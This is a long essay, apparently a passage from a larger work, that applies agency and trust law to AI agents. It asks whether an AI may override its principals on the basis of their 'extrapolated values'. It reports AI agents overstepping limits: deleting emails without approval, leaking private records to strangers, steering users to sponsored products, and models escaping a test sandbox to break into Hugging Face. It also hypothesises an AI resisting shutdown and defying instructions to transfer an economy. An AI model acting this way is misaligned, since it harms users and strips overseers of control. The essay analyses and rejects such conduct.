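The court thought that a child could benefit from saving a brother or sister, but only if the two already had a close relationship. The twins had met Jean Pierre twice, for about two hours each time, and their mother had asked that nobody tell them he was their half-brother. The parent giving consent would also have to understand the risks, and the child would need emotional support from the person who normally looked after them. Only the twins' mother could give that support, and she opposed the operation.

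A doctor had testified that altruism itself benefits a donor. The judges agreed that this might be a factor but wouldn't rely on it in the abstract. They also refused to order the preliminary blood test, since there was no point in finding a match if the twins weren't going to donate.

The Illinois judges reviewed the earlier transplant cases and concluded that, whatever courts had said about substituted judgment, those that approved a transplant had looked for a benefit to the donor. In 1979, for example, a Texas court let a mother consent to removing a kidney from her disabled fourteen-year-old daughter for the girl's younger brother. The siblings were close, and the court found strong evidence that the girl would benefit psychologically.

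Day's complaint about thin soup still has some merit. The value of a brother's visits to someone like Jerry is hard to measure, and a judge who badly wants to save a life may find the benefit he needs. But the requirement does limit what judges can approve, and because of it Richard kept his kidney and the twins kept their bone marrow.

### Whose conscience counts

These cases don't all require the person to hold the moral view behind the sacrifice. Jerry Strunk probably had no view about organ donation, and the earl whose servant got a pension had left no evidence of a moral view about the pension. *Clore* required the person to hold the view, *X v A* treated holding it as insufficient, and Matthews thought it helpful but not strictly necessary.

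When the courts approved a sacrifice, they nearly always found that the person either recognised the obligation or would benefit in some other way, such as by keeping a beloved brother. The Jersey judges didn't consider morality alone a sufficient reason to make Sheikh Fahad repay his victim, and the Wisconsin majority wasn't persuaded by a confident prediction that Richard would have been generous.

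The earl's pension is the main exception. The Lord Chancellor relied only on his belief that the earl would have approved. But he was asking about this particular earl, and supporting an old servant was conventional for an earl. The pension also came out of the earl's income and didn't deplete his estate. Giving the estate away because a wiser earl might have rejected inherited wealth would have required a much bolder guess.

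Nobody in these cases argued that a competent person's refusal to donate could be overruled because she would change her mind after enough reflection. Richard and the twins couldn't make a legally effective refusal, and the courts still protected them. It would be odd if someone who could understand and reject the proposal had less protection than they did.

### Gifts under a power of attorney

A person can avoid some of this guesswork by authorising gifts in advance. Under section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, even an agent with general authority to manage the principal's affairs can make gifts only if the power of attorney specifically allows them. The agent's duty to follow the principal's known expectations doesn't let him make gifts without that permission, because it governs only how he uses the powers she gave him.

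According to the official comment in the Colorado Code (2021), permission to make gifts doesn't give an agent unlimited authority either, and section 217 of the model law applies unless the document granting the permission changes it. Under Colorado's version, *C.R.S. Section 15-14-740*, a general permission to make gifts normally caps what each recipient can get, based on annual federal dollar limits.

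Section 217 also guides the agent's choice of gifts. Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) requires gifts to fit the principal's objectives, as far as the agent actually knows them. If he doesn't, he must consider her best interest, including factors such as the value and nature of her property. Colorado's list of factors includes her history of making gifts.

Suppose a woman has sent an animal shelter $500 every Christmas for twenty years, and then develops dementia. If her power of attorney lets her agent make gifts, he can sensibly continue the donations. Suppose he instead sends $5,000 to a malaria charity, because he thinks that malaria nets would do far more good and that she would have agreed if she had studied the evidence. Supporting malaria charities was never one of her known objectives, so he is supporting a cause that he cares about, and he may not even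 be serving the values he predicts for her.

If her document didn't mention gifts, he would have no authority to send the shelter its $500 either. The rule makes her decide about gifts while she still can, though it can seem petty when everyone knows what she would want. Deciding early matters because agents under these powers often act for people who can no longer check their bank statements, and a gift brings nothing back that would make the loss easier to notice or recover.

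### How much, and with whose approval

None of the courts set a percentage above which a trust payment is too large. The priest's wife was refused three-quarters and the Jersey beneficiary got half, but in the Jersey case the family was also united and the fund would still contain tens of millions of pounds after the payment. Paying out a seventh of a small fund that someone needs for her care could be harder to justify than paying out half of a huge one.

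A large gift makes it harder to believe that the trustees are helping the beneficiary who feels morally obliged to give it at all. It also takes more from other people with an interest in the fund, who may never have felt that obligation. A trustee can't justify the loss to them with evidence of the beneficiary's conscience, however strong.

Le Poidevin advises trustees to get a court order before making a substantial donation. They can ask the court either to take the decision for them or to approve one they have already made. Hart said judges should be cautious about giving this approval. People who would lose from the donation may not have seen all the documents or been able to question the trustees' witnesses, as they could if they sued afterwards. If the evidence left any doubt, he would therefore resolve it against the proposal.

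Court approval mattered even more for operations. Osborne held that Jerry's mother, although legally responsible for him, had no power to consent to the removal of his kidney when his life wasn't in danger. The county court couldn't authorise it either. Only a court with the old general power to protect people who couldn't protect themselves could do so.

Charity trustees have also needed permission to act on conscience alone. In *Re Snowden* (1970), Mr Justice Cross held that the court or the Attorney-General could authorise a charity to make a payment simply because its trustees believed the charity had a moral obligation to pay.

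## Whether an AI can owe these duties, and to whom

The brokers, trustees and guardians in the court cases were all people or organisations. An AI system is neither, and American common law doesn't currently treat one as an agent. If a shopping program buys something its user told it not to buy, it hasn't breached a legal duty of obedience, because it doesn't owe one.

People who write about AI use fiduciary law to support three different claims. Some think an AI system could itself be an agent in law. Others think the companies that build or supply AI systems should owe fiduciary duties to their users. A more modest claim is that engineers should build these systems to behave as a loyal agent would, even if nobody has a legal duty to. One can consistently accept the modest claim and reject the other two.

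### Whether software can be an agent in law

Under section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement of Agency, only a "person" can be an agent. The term covers individuals, governments, organisations with legal capacity, and any other entity that can legally hold rights and incur obligations. A comment on the section, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), states that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment describes programs as instruments of the people who use them.

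A company can't blame its chatbot as it might blame a disobedient employee. Air Canada's chatbot once promised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, and the airline was liable for the mistake.

Agency also requires consent from both sides. A broker can turn a client away, and takes on duties by accepting the job. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software can't have a consensual relationship with anyone, since one person builds it and often another sets it running. An AI system that declines some requests hasn't necessarily agreed to perform the others, because a developer can train it to refuse certain tasks.

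Legal consent doesn't require a human mind, though. A company has no thoughts of its own, yet it can be an agent because the law lets it make contracts and recognises certain people as speaking for it. The obstacle for software seems to be its lack of legal capacity, which a legislature could grant. The comment on section 1.04 says that programs are instruments "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later.

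Kolt points out that the comment cites only one article in support and doesn't mention earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, John Fischer, argued in 1997 that if someone uses a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the computer the same way. Matthew Scherer adds that agency law already assumes that agents will have discretion and will sometimes act against their instructions. On this view, disobedience by an AI is the kind of problem agency law is meant to handle.

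The practical objection to calling an AI an agent is that it could help the people who deploy the AI escape responsibility. Suppose a shop lets an AI run its online sales without supervision, and the AI defrauds customers. The shop might argue that the AI acted beyond its authority, or that nobody controlled it closely enough for the shop to be liable. If either argument succeeded, the customers could sue only the AI, which has no money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Treating the AI as the shop's instrument avoids this problem, and seems the better rule while AI systems have no assets.

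Giving AI systems legal capacity wouldn't solve every problem either. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, mentions Wyoming's experiment with companies called decentralized autonomous organizations as a possible step towards legal personality. It argues that an AI with legal personality would still be unfit to be an agent, because several companies would still shape its behaviour and no single user could have its undivided loyalty.

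### Making the companies fiduciaries

The same submission imagines a literary agency called LitAI, which uses AI systems to pitch new authors' books to hundreds of publishers. LitAI might be an author's agent, with the software as its tool. It would then owe her the ordinary duties of an agent, including the duty to follow her lawful instructions.

Many users have no such agent. If a traveller asks an airline's own AI to book a flight for less than $300, the software acts for the airline, and the traveller is the other party to the sale. If a writer uses a program to update her blog, she is doing it herself with a tool.

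*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), argues that the common law is unlikely to make AI companies fiduciaries, because agency requires the principal to directly control what the agent does. It recommends that the US Congress create the duty by statute and place it on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. Placing the duty on the software would be useless, since nobody could enforce it.

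One of their examples is an Amazon feature called "Buy for Me", which launched in April 2025 and buys products from other companies' websites for people using the Amazon app. It may save shoppers time, but Amazon has its own reasons to keep them in its app, collect data about what they buy from competitors, and steer them towards its advertisers. Amazon doesn't tell shoppers how its software weighs these interests against theirs.

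The brief proposes four obligations for companies. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions. They could not let the agent steer users towards the companies' own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

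These duties would apply only when an agent acts with authority a user has delegated, and only within the scope of that authority. This limit follows a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, under which an organisation is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Genasci Smith and her co-authors would start with healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe such duties. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 has some of the same aims. It would create a federal register of trusted providers and forbid behaviour that benefits a provider's agent "to the detriment of the user".

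In 2015 the law professor Jack Balkin suggested treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries" because they hold so much personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction", an objection that also applies to AI. A company that makes its money from advertisers will find it hard to put users first, and its directors must also consider shareholders.

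Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and financial companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. The case for a duty is also stronger for AI agents than it was for social networks. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, note that users rarely gave platforms specific tasks, whereas someone who tells an AI to rearrange her afternoon meetings has delegated a task much as she would to an assistant.

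A statute that imposes a duty of loyalty would have to limit what users could sign away, or companies could remove the duty through terms that users rarely read. Providers' terms of service already often cap their liability, require arbitration and prevent users from suing as a group. Private lawsuits would also miss many breaches. A customer who pays $30 too much for a hotel room may never find out, and wouldn't sue over $30 if she did. The Stanford brief therefore also proposes that companies report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Those incidents would include major and harmful departures from a user's instructions.

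Most of these obligations target companies that profit at a user's expense. An AI that disobeys for what it calculates to be the user's good may have no commission to disclose, though some of its actions would still need advance approval. A duty to act in users' "best interests" could be more troublesome, because trustees sometimes serve a person's interests by refusing her requests. The brief limits the duty to the delegated task, so a company couldn't easily use it to justify replacing the task. A statute should probably also state that the duty gives no power to overrule a competent user.

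### Loyalty as a design target

Engineers can use the idea of loyalty without waiting for Congress to pass a law. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks for an item costing less than $500. The AI finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the AI's supplier has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

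AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a law professor, argue that these aims leave out loyalty. The AI in their example completes the task within the budget and need not say anything false, but the user never learns about the other $25. Training against harm may not prevent this, because it has mostly concerned matters such as bomb-making and discrimination. Riedl and Desai propose that developers include loyalty and disclosure in what they mean by honesty and harmlessness.

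In their later article, Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law to software directly. They treat that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and think engineers can sometimes achieve those goals more reliably than courts can. For example, an employee may ignore a duty to report what he has bought, but a developer can make a program record every purchase. Software also depends on interfaces that other companies control. Even if a program has worked out that its user needs blueberries, it can't order them from a shop whose system won't accept the order.

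Technical limits work only if the system can't get around them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a restricted test environment, stolen credentials and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident weakens the case for relying on interfaces to control very capable systems, though it doesn't mean that ordinary shopping programs will do the same.

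Access controls also can't settle how an AI should interpret an instruction. In one incident that Riedl and Desai mention, an AI shopping agent paid $31.43, including fees, for a dozen eggs. The user presumably wanted eggs at a sensible price, but a grocery order doesn't specify one, and what counts as sensible might change during a bird flu outbreak. Kolt discusses a proposal to build AI systems that are uncertain about what their users want and therefore more likely to ask. This resembles the rule that an agent who has time should telephone the principal.

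Kolt also suggests presuming that an AI's action is disloyal until the AI has explained how the action serves the user. This could expose crude failures, such as the $450 purchase. It is less useful against a system that can write a persuasive defence of almost anything, and Kolt notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

"Be loyal" is an incomplete target because loyalty might mean following someone's words, wishes, interests or idealised values. A model that learned loyalty from cases about brokers would treat a clear refusal as final, while one that learned from cases about trustees might consider the refusal and then do what it thought best. Developers who adopt fiduciary standards still have to choose which kind of fiduciary the model should imitate.

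### How current systems behave

John Nay's *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), which Kolt cites, was an early case study in using legal standards to communicate with AI systems. More recent tests examine what models do when someone else has an interest in the result.

Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wu and others, who tested 23 language models on commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some harmful behaviour came from the system prompt, the instructions that the company supplies and the user normally doesn't see. When the system prompt included instructions to promote predatory services such as payday loans, the models followed them, obeying the company rather than the customer.

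Another study they describe, by Shapira and others (2026), found that AI agents could also end up serving outsiders. After a non-owner made an urgent-sounding request, agents disclosed 124 emails containing medical records, bank details and Social Security numbers. An agent can evidently state the right rule and still not follow it. In a separate case, one noted that it should consult its owner before acting on a stranger's request about some files, then carried out the request anyway.

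Systems sometimes disobey even when nobody is trying to influence them. In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox after she asked it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. That is one person's account, but the UK's AI Security Institute also found unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, according to the Stanford brief. Some of the agents tried to deceive real people. Such tests don't measure how often agents misbehave in everyday use, and none of these results involves an AI that overrode its user based on a careful estimate of the user's deeper values.

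### A developer, a company and a customer

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on another firm's language model. The model's developer has trained it never to reveal stored card numbers, and the travel company has told it to favour partner hotels. A customer, Priya, asks it for the cheapest decent room in Lisbon and the number of the card she saved last year.

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't offer undivided loyalty because so many parties control them. Developers set the model's basic behaviour, other companies add instructions and tools, and the user sees only her own part of the conversation. *Agents Aren't Agents*, which appears to be an earlier version of their paper, also says that developers' safety instructions take priority over users' requests.

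This is a real difficulty, but human agents also work under other people's rules. A stockbroker's firm may forbid certain trades, and the client can accept the limited service or go elsewhere. Similarly, the rule about card numbers restricts what the assistant will do for Priya but doesn't use her request to benefit someone else. The instruction about partner hotels does, and it is disloyal unless she knows about it and agrees. The number of parties seems to matter less than whether one of them is secretly using the user's task for its own purposes.

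An AI that obeyed its user completely would create different dangers, because it would carry out even illegal or harmful orders. Cullen O'Keefe and others call such systems "AI henchmen." An agent needn't follow unlawful instructions, so a developer can make an AI refuse to help with a robbery without making it disloyal.

Section 3.16 of the Restatement lets several people appoint the same agent for one transaction, as when a married couple hires an estate agent to sell their house. This gets harder if the principals want different things. Kolt imagines a buyer and a seller negotiating a price through AI systems from the same company. Lawyers can sometimes deal with a conflict by getting everyone's informed consent, but a popular AI system may have millions of users to ask.

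Kolt concludes that AI agents shouldn't be loyal to their users alone, because they could harm other people on a large scale. An AI running an online shop, for example, might discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods whose production damages the environment. He wants AI agents to promote a more diverse set of interests and values. Desai and Riedl object that someone who must serve many interests needs to know which comes first, and can otherwise be unable to decide.

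They have a point, and paralysis may not be the worst outcome, because an agent with many interests to serve can usually find one that supports what it already favours. Addressing Kolt's worry about outsiders also doesn't require making them principals. A builder must avoid dropping bricks on the neighbours, but he doesn't work for them or take their instructions. Developers can similarly limit the harm an AI does to other people while leaving its user in charge of the task.

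### Humanity as a principal

If a developer made an AI loyal to humanity to avoid choosing among users, the AI would have no principal under agency law. Humanity isn't an individual, an organisation or a government, and nobody has authority to speak for it. It can't give an instruction, cancel one, approve an unauthorised act or dismiss an agent. The supporters of California's marriage initiative had an election result behind them, which such an AI would lack, but they still failed to qualify as agents because nobody could direct them.

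Governments can be principals, and several could jointly instruct an AI if they agreed on how to do it. They would give the instructions through officials with the power to change them.

A trust is a closer comparison. Kolt cites Paul Miller and Andrew Gold's observation that some fiduciaries, such as the trustees of a charity, serve abstract purposes rather than particular people. People with control over an AI could direct it to benefit humanity under written terms, but they would have to decide how much discretion it had, and someone would need the power to enforce the terms. An AI that merely adopted humanity as its beneficiary would have no such terms, and it could justify defying its operators by claiming to act for humanity, a principal that can never contradict it.

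### Without pay, reputation or fear

A broker who defies a client may owe damages, forfeit his pay and lose other clients. Kolt doubts that these threats would influence an AI. It has no savings or commission to lose, and doesn't by default care what anyone thinks of it. The law professor Mark Lemley and his co-author Bryan Casey write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

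Engineers could give an AI its own money and train it to protect its balance. Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent, because the AI would have something to gain at its user's expense. Training it to value its freedom, so that it feared being switched off, could lead it to resist shutdown.

An AI's lack of self-interest is an advantage in that the AI has no reason to take a secret commission, although its supplier might. Kolt thinks AI systems often cause harm through incompetence rather than bad motives, in which case a bonus wouldn't help much. But he also cites limited but growing evidence that some systems pursue something like their own interests.

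But self-interest also restrains people who mean well. A broker who is sure that his client should keep her shares knows that he will have to pay if he disobeys her and is wrong. That gives him a reason to telephone her even when he feels certain. An AI with the same confidence has nothing to lose, so its developers have to give it some other reason to ask.

Closer supervision could replace some of these incentives. AI systems can keep detailed records of what they do, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with employees. Kolt mentions a study in which researchers built deceptive models to test whether safety methods worked. But people can't read everything a fast system produces. Other AI systems could help, though they may have the same faults as the ones they monitor.

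Companies have money and reputations to lose, so legal penalties can still deter them. Kolt suggests assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, which would give developers a reason to test their systems before releasing them. Cheong and colleagues warn that it may be hard to prove which company caused a failure when one trained the model, another hosted it and a third added the tools. Compensation also has limits, because although a travel company can refund a hotel room, no company could pay for the damage if an AI transferred much of an economy to the wrong people.

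Stopping such a transfer before it happened would be safer. At present an AI agent often logs in with its user's own credentials, so a bank can't tell whether the user or the agent is making a payment, or whether she authorised it. Genasci Smith and her co-authors want standard digital credentials that would tell the bank who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has allowed it to do. The credentials would cover a single task, expire quickly and be revocable. If Priya had authorised only a hotel booking, the bank could refuse to let the assistant empty her savings account, however good its reasons were. This would work only if the bank checked the credentials every time and the AI couldn't steal ones that allowed more.

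## How the rules classify an AI that follows extrapolated values

In the opening example, the AI defies plain instructions and starts transferring control of an economy to digital minds, because it estimates that its principals would want this if they were wiser. Suppose no bank or credential check stops it, and someone later has to decide whether it was loyal.

No court has decided a case about an AI that follows extrapolated values, so the classifications below apply rules from courts, legislatures and the American Law Institute by analogy. They treat the AI as if it had accepted the job of an agent or trustee and owed the usual duties. A lawyer could reasonably dispute some of them.

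It makes sense to classify an AI under these rules even before its legal status is settled. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. The agents' actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whether or not the agents can be sued.

Here, an agent is *loyal* if it stays within its authority and acts for its principal. It is *disobedient* if it departs from a valid instruction, and *disloyal* if it uses its position for somebody else or deceives the principal, and it can be both. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, scores the two separately. An agent breaches loyalty if it commits the person to terms worse than her current limit, and breaches its authority if it takes a binding step she hasn't permitted. An agent that signed an excellent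 deal without permission would pass on loyalty and fail on authority. An agent that accepted a price below her current limit because she would accept it if she were more generous would fail on loyalty, since the test uses the limit she has now.

### Why the transfer is worse than disobedience

If the AI built a factory against its principals' instructions because it expected them to profit, it would be disobedient, but perhaps nothing worse if it told them promptly. The transfer to digital minds is different because it gives the principals' resources to someone else. A broker who secretly gives a client's money to flood victims is disloyal even though he keeps none of it, and the AI is in much the same position.

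The AI could answer that the transfer benefits its principals, because people care about more than their own comfort and these people would care about digital minds if they thought about it for long enough. English trustees can sometimes make a similar argument, since a gift to charity may benefit a beneficiary who feels obliged to make it. But in nearly all the court cases the beneficiary recognised the obligation, whereas the AI's principals have rejected it.

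The AI also couldn't defend itself by proving that its estimate of the principal's extrapolated values was accurate or that nobody was harmed. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that AI developers owe fiduciary duties to people who rely on their assistants, and that a developer can breach those duties without harming anyone. Similarly, courts order disloyal human agents to give up secret profits even when the principal lost nothing.

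The classification changes with the facts. Each row below changes one fact or spells one out, and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| The fact | Governing rule | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | Authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes | Loyal if the reading is reasonable; disobedient if the AI honestly but unreasonably reads a vague phrase as permission for a large transfer | People who want help running a power grid haven't thereby agreed to give it away |
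| The instruction is explicit and the AI can reach the humans | An agent must follow lawful instructions and may not use the principal's property for others | Disobedient and disloyal | The AI knows their answer and gives their resources away regardless |
| There is no time to ask | Emergency power to disobey, where the law recognises one | Loyal for a temporary step that clearly serves the humans; disloyal for a permanent transfer they have already refused | An emergency excuses an agent for not asking, but doesn't cancel an answer it already has |
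| The humans made the AI trustee of their extrapolated values and later tell it to stop | The terms of the trust, including any power to revoke it | Loyal if the trust is valid and they have no power to end it; disobedient and disloyal if they kept that power | A trustee's freedom to refuse comes from the trust, and lasts only as long as the trust does |
| The humans lack capacity | Someone with legal authority decides by substituted judgment or best interests | Loyal if the AI has that authority and follows what it knows of their actual values; disloyal if it makes large gifts that nobody authorised | Authority to manage property doesn't normally include authority to give it away |
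| The AI hides what it is doing | An agent must tell the principal important facts | Disloyal | Secrecy prevents the humans from reversing the transfer |
| The AI or its kind would receive what it cedes | A conflict of interest requires informed consent | Disloyal if the AI itself gains and they haven't consented; less clear if only similar minds gain | An estimate is harder to trust when the estimator profits from it |

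### Some closer calls

An ambiguous instruction gives the AI some freedom. If its principals said only "keep humans in charge", it could probably let a digital mind schedule freight trains. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who asks an agent to send a document overnight without naming a courier. The agent can choose one, but if the limit was $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. Repayment works there because the mistake is small and money can correct it. It wouldn't work for a mistaken transfer of the railways, so the AI should first ask its principals whether the instruction allows one.

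The emergency rule would cover some cases. Suppose a dam's control system is failing, the engineers are unreachable for ten minutes, and a digital mind could operate the gates. The AI could hand over the controls, tell the engineers as soon as it reached them, and take the controls back when they asked. It couldn't use the same rule to give the digital mind permanent control of the dam. Its principals have already refused that, so it has nothing left to ask them, even if the chance to do it would disappear by evening.

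If an illness left all the AI's principals permanently unable to make decisions, its authority as their agent would normally end. If a court then appointed it as their guardian, it would have to start from what those particular people valued rather than from their extrapolated values. That would include any attachment to human control that the AI thought a wiser person would lose. The AI also couldn't establish incapacity by pointing out how much better it reasons than its principals do.

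The row about "its kind" is the hardest to apply. A human trustee who gives money to other humans has no conflict of interest merely because they belong to the same species, so an AI can't have one merely because the recipients are also digital. Gifts to copies of the same model would be more suspicious, as would gifts to minds that could later decide whether to switch the AI off. New York's rule about interests that would naturally influence an agent seems to fit those cases, though the judges who made it were considering timber brokers. The original example assumes that the AI has nothing to gain. In practice its principals would have trouble checking this, because any assurance that the AI is disinterested would come from the same system that estimated their values.

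### What writers on alignment say an AI should follow

AI alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to act as people want or as they should, have debated similar choices without relying much on trust law. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values.

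Following instructions literally can go badly. In a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, an AI that researchers had trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that followed the researchers' intentions would have finished it. But people can intend something foolish or cruel, and a system that works much faster than they do may have to act before they have formed any intention.

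Revealed preferences are the ones an AI could infer from behaviour, but the inference is unreliable because many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. People also adapt to hardship. Someone who has always been poor may ask for little because she believes little is available, and an AI that took her requests at face value would help to keep her poor. A defender of extrapolated values could fairly cite this as a good reason to look past what people ask for.

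Informed preferences are what a person would want if she were rational and had the facts, which makes them the closest of the six to extrapolated values. Gabriel worries that the AI has to correct the preferences it observes, and so relies on someone's idea of what counts as a correction. He also worries that a perfectly rational, well-informed person might still want to hurt herself or others. Yudkowsky's proposal partly addresses the second worry by also imagining people as closer to who they wish they were, but that requires a bigger correction to their observed preferences.

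Authorisation is a separate issue from both worries. Agency law would still require the principals to have authorised what the AI did, even if the AI made its corrections perfectly and they had admirable values.

Gabriel treats something like the question of permission as a political question. He thinks reasonable people would still disagree even if someone discovered the true moral theory, and that argument alone probably wouldn't persuade them. Building a powerful AI around the theory anyway could lead to "forms of domination". He would rather look for a fair way to choose principles. One method he considers comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what people would agree to if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that these people would want opportunities for human control, partly because they would value their own freedom.

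If he is right, extrapolation may undermine the AI's case. Wiser versions of its principals might think that digital minds deserve more, but that an AI shouldn't hand anything over to them until the actual, less wise principals agree. Similarly, many parents want their adult children to make better choices but don't want anyone to force them. To follow its principals' extrapolated values, the AI would have to extrapolate their views about being overruled as well as their views about digital minds.

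*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values and shouldn't themselves be an AI's target. This seems at first to support an AI that defies its principal, because an instruction might then be just more evidence, which a good enough model of the principal's values could outweigh.

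But an instruction changes an agent's authority as well as giving evidence of what the principal wants. When Anna tells her broker not to sell her brewery shares, he learns something about her wishes and loses his authority to sell. Better evidence about her values can correct his view of what she wants, but it can't restore that authority. The alternative in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also differs from extrapolation, since it favours working out terms on which people with different values can live together.

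### Writers who start from law

Other researchers want AI systems to follow legal rules directly. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others that AI agents should refuse to do anything illegal, even if it would serve their principals. This limits obedience much as the word "lawful" does in the Restatement's duty to follow instructions. The proposal lets an AI refuse illegal orders but doesn't give it a plan of its own to carry out.

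The proposal may even count against the transfer, because a person who gave away an economy's assets without any right to do so might be committing a crime. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that recent statutes in California and New York already refer to the risk of AI systems doing things that would be theft or extortion if a human did them. They acknowledge that it is less clear how crimes that depend on intent would apply to AI, because courts developed the concept of intent for people.

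Kolt and colleagues survey ways to use legal rules, interpretive methods and structures in designing AI. They cite John Nay's 2022 work to support the hope that legal data and methods will keep pace as AI improves. Their example of a structure borrowed from agency law is an AI personal assistant that handles a user's money. It would act within a defined scope, avoid conflicts of interest and ask the user when an instruction was unclear. An AI built on that model would have asked its principals about digital minds and accepted their answer.

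Some proposals would make AI act strictly in its users' best interests, but an AI that learned the phrase "best interests" from trust law might use it to justify refusing its users' instructions.

Kolt and colleagues treat legal compliance as a minimum. They think a well-aligned AI would refuse to comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and they accept that breaking the law can sometimes be right, as in some acts of civil disobedience. So an AI might rightly refuse an instruction that no court would call unlawful. If the digital minds already existed and could suffer, and the AI's principals told it to torture them for entertainment, it should refuse. But even that order would justify only refusing to take part and perhaps trying to protect the victims, not giving them the economy. An instruction to keep resources in human hands is much less terrible, so it wouldn't justify giving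 them the economy either.

### A mandate to ignore later orders

The AI has a better defence if people appointed it to follow extrapolated values. Suppose that twenty years ago a country's citizens voted to give it a written mandate to do what they would want on reflection, even if they later told it to do something else. They knew that earlier generations had denied rights to people it was convenient to ignore, and they worried that they would treat digital minds the same way. When they now order the AI to keep everything in human hands, it replies that they foresaw this order and told it to follow what they would want on reflection instead.

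On this account, the transfer is not disobedient, because the values are the citizens' own and the citizens decided to have a machine enforce them. People often bind themselves for good reasons. For example, a man might give a friend his car keys before a party and tell her not to return them however much he begs. She would be no use to him if she gave them back at the first complaint. Yudkowsky's machine would have a similar defence if it refused the citizens' later demands.

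Under agency law, the mandate is only an earlier instruction, and the citizens can revoke it even if they promised not to. Parfit's nobleman couldn't have kept his land and appointed an agent to overrule his older self, and the citizens are trying to do much the same. The friend with the car keys is in a stronger position because the man asking for them is drunk, but she has to return them once he is sober. The citizens are sober, and they don't lack capacity just because they fall short of their own ideals, as everyone does.

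If the citizens transferred property to the AI in a trust whose terms they had no power to change, the AI could properly refuse an order to stop, which it couldn't do as their agent. American courts tend to enforce such terms, as in Claflin v. Claflin, while English courts might let the beneficiaries end the trust, as in Saunders v. Vautier.

But people can put only their own property in trust. The citizens could contribute their savings, but not the land and wages of those who voted against the mandate or were children at the time. Much of what the AI controls may not be property. No particular generation owns the power to set taxes or command an army the way Anna owns her shares.

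The terms would also be unusually hard to enforce. A judge can check whether a trustee has paid for a grandson's education as required by reading the trust deed and the school bills. But if a trustee must do what people would want after centuries of reflection, the trustee may be the only one able to say what the terms require. California doesn't let an agent with broad authority define the scope of its own job, and this trustee would come close to doing so. The citizens could reduce the problem by writing narrower terms, such as a fixed share of tax revenue for digital minds that pass an agreed test of sentience. Other people could then check whether the AI had followed the terms, and the AI would hardly need to extrapolate.

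In practice, a company might write the mandate when it trains the AI. Lange bases a developer's duties on what the developer has undertaken to do, and a developer can give an undertaking through a product's design. An assistant that presents itself as working for its users invites them to rely on it, and fiduciary law will often hold the supplier to that even if the contract disclaims it. So if a company sold an AI as a system that follows orders but trained it to follow its own estimate of people's ideal values, the company couldn't fairly call that training its customers' mandate. Lange is writing about assistants that people use for weeks or months, so applying the argument to an AI that runs an economy is another analogy.

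Lange also notes a rival theory, from Easterbrook and Fischel, that fiduciary duties are simply the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. This theory gives the AI little support, even though both rely on a hypothetical choice, because the choice in the theory is about the terms of the job. Few people negotiating with an AI would agree to let it override them based on a private estimate, and these principals have already told it their terms.

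### People who don't exist yet

The AI can reply that the people giving it orders aren't the only ones with a stake. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and they can't be asked whether humans should keep control. Gabriel observes that an AI aligned with the preferences of living people will give future people only as much weight as the living do, which may be little for those in the distant future. He thinks it better to start from the idea that future people matter in their own right.

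Trust law partly supports this, since living beneficiaries can't simply divide a fund among themselves if unborn children may be entitled to some of it. The citizens who want the AI to stop might be in a similar position, especially if they had also asked it to look after their descendants.

This limits what living people may do, but it doesn't give the AI authority to speak for the unborn. An English judge who consents on their behalf has legal authority and mustn't have a stake in the result. Protecting the unborn also usually means keeping the fund intact, whereas the AI is giving it away. If future humans would rather have kept control, a permanent transfer would harm them too. An AI that was unsure what they would want should avoid permanent steps in either direction.

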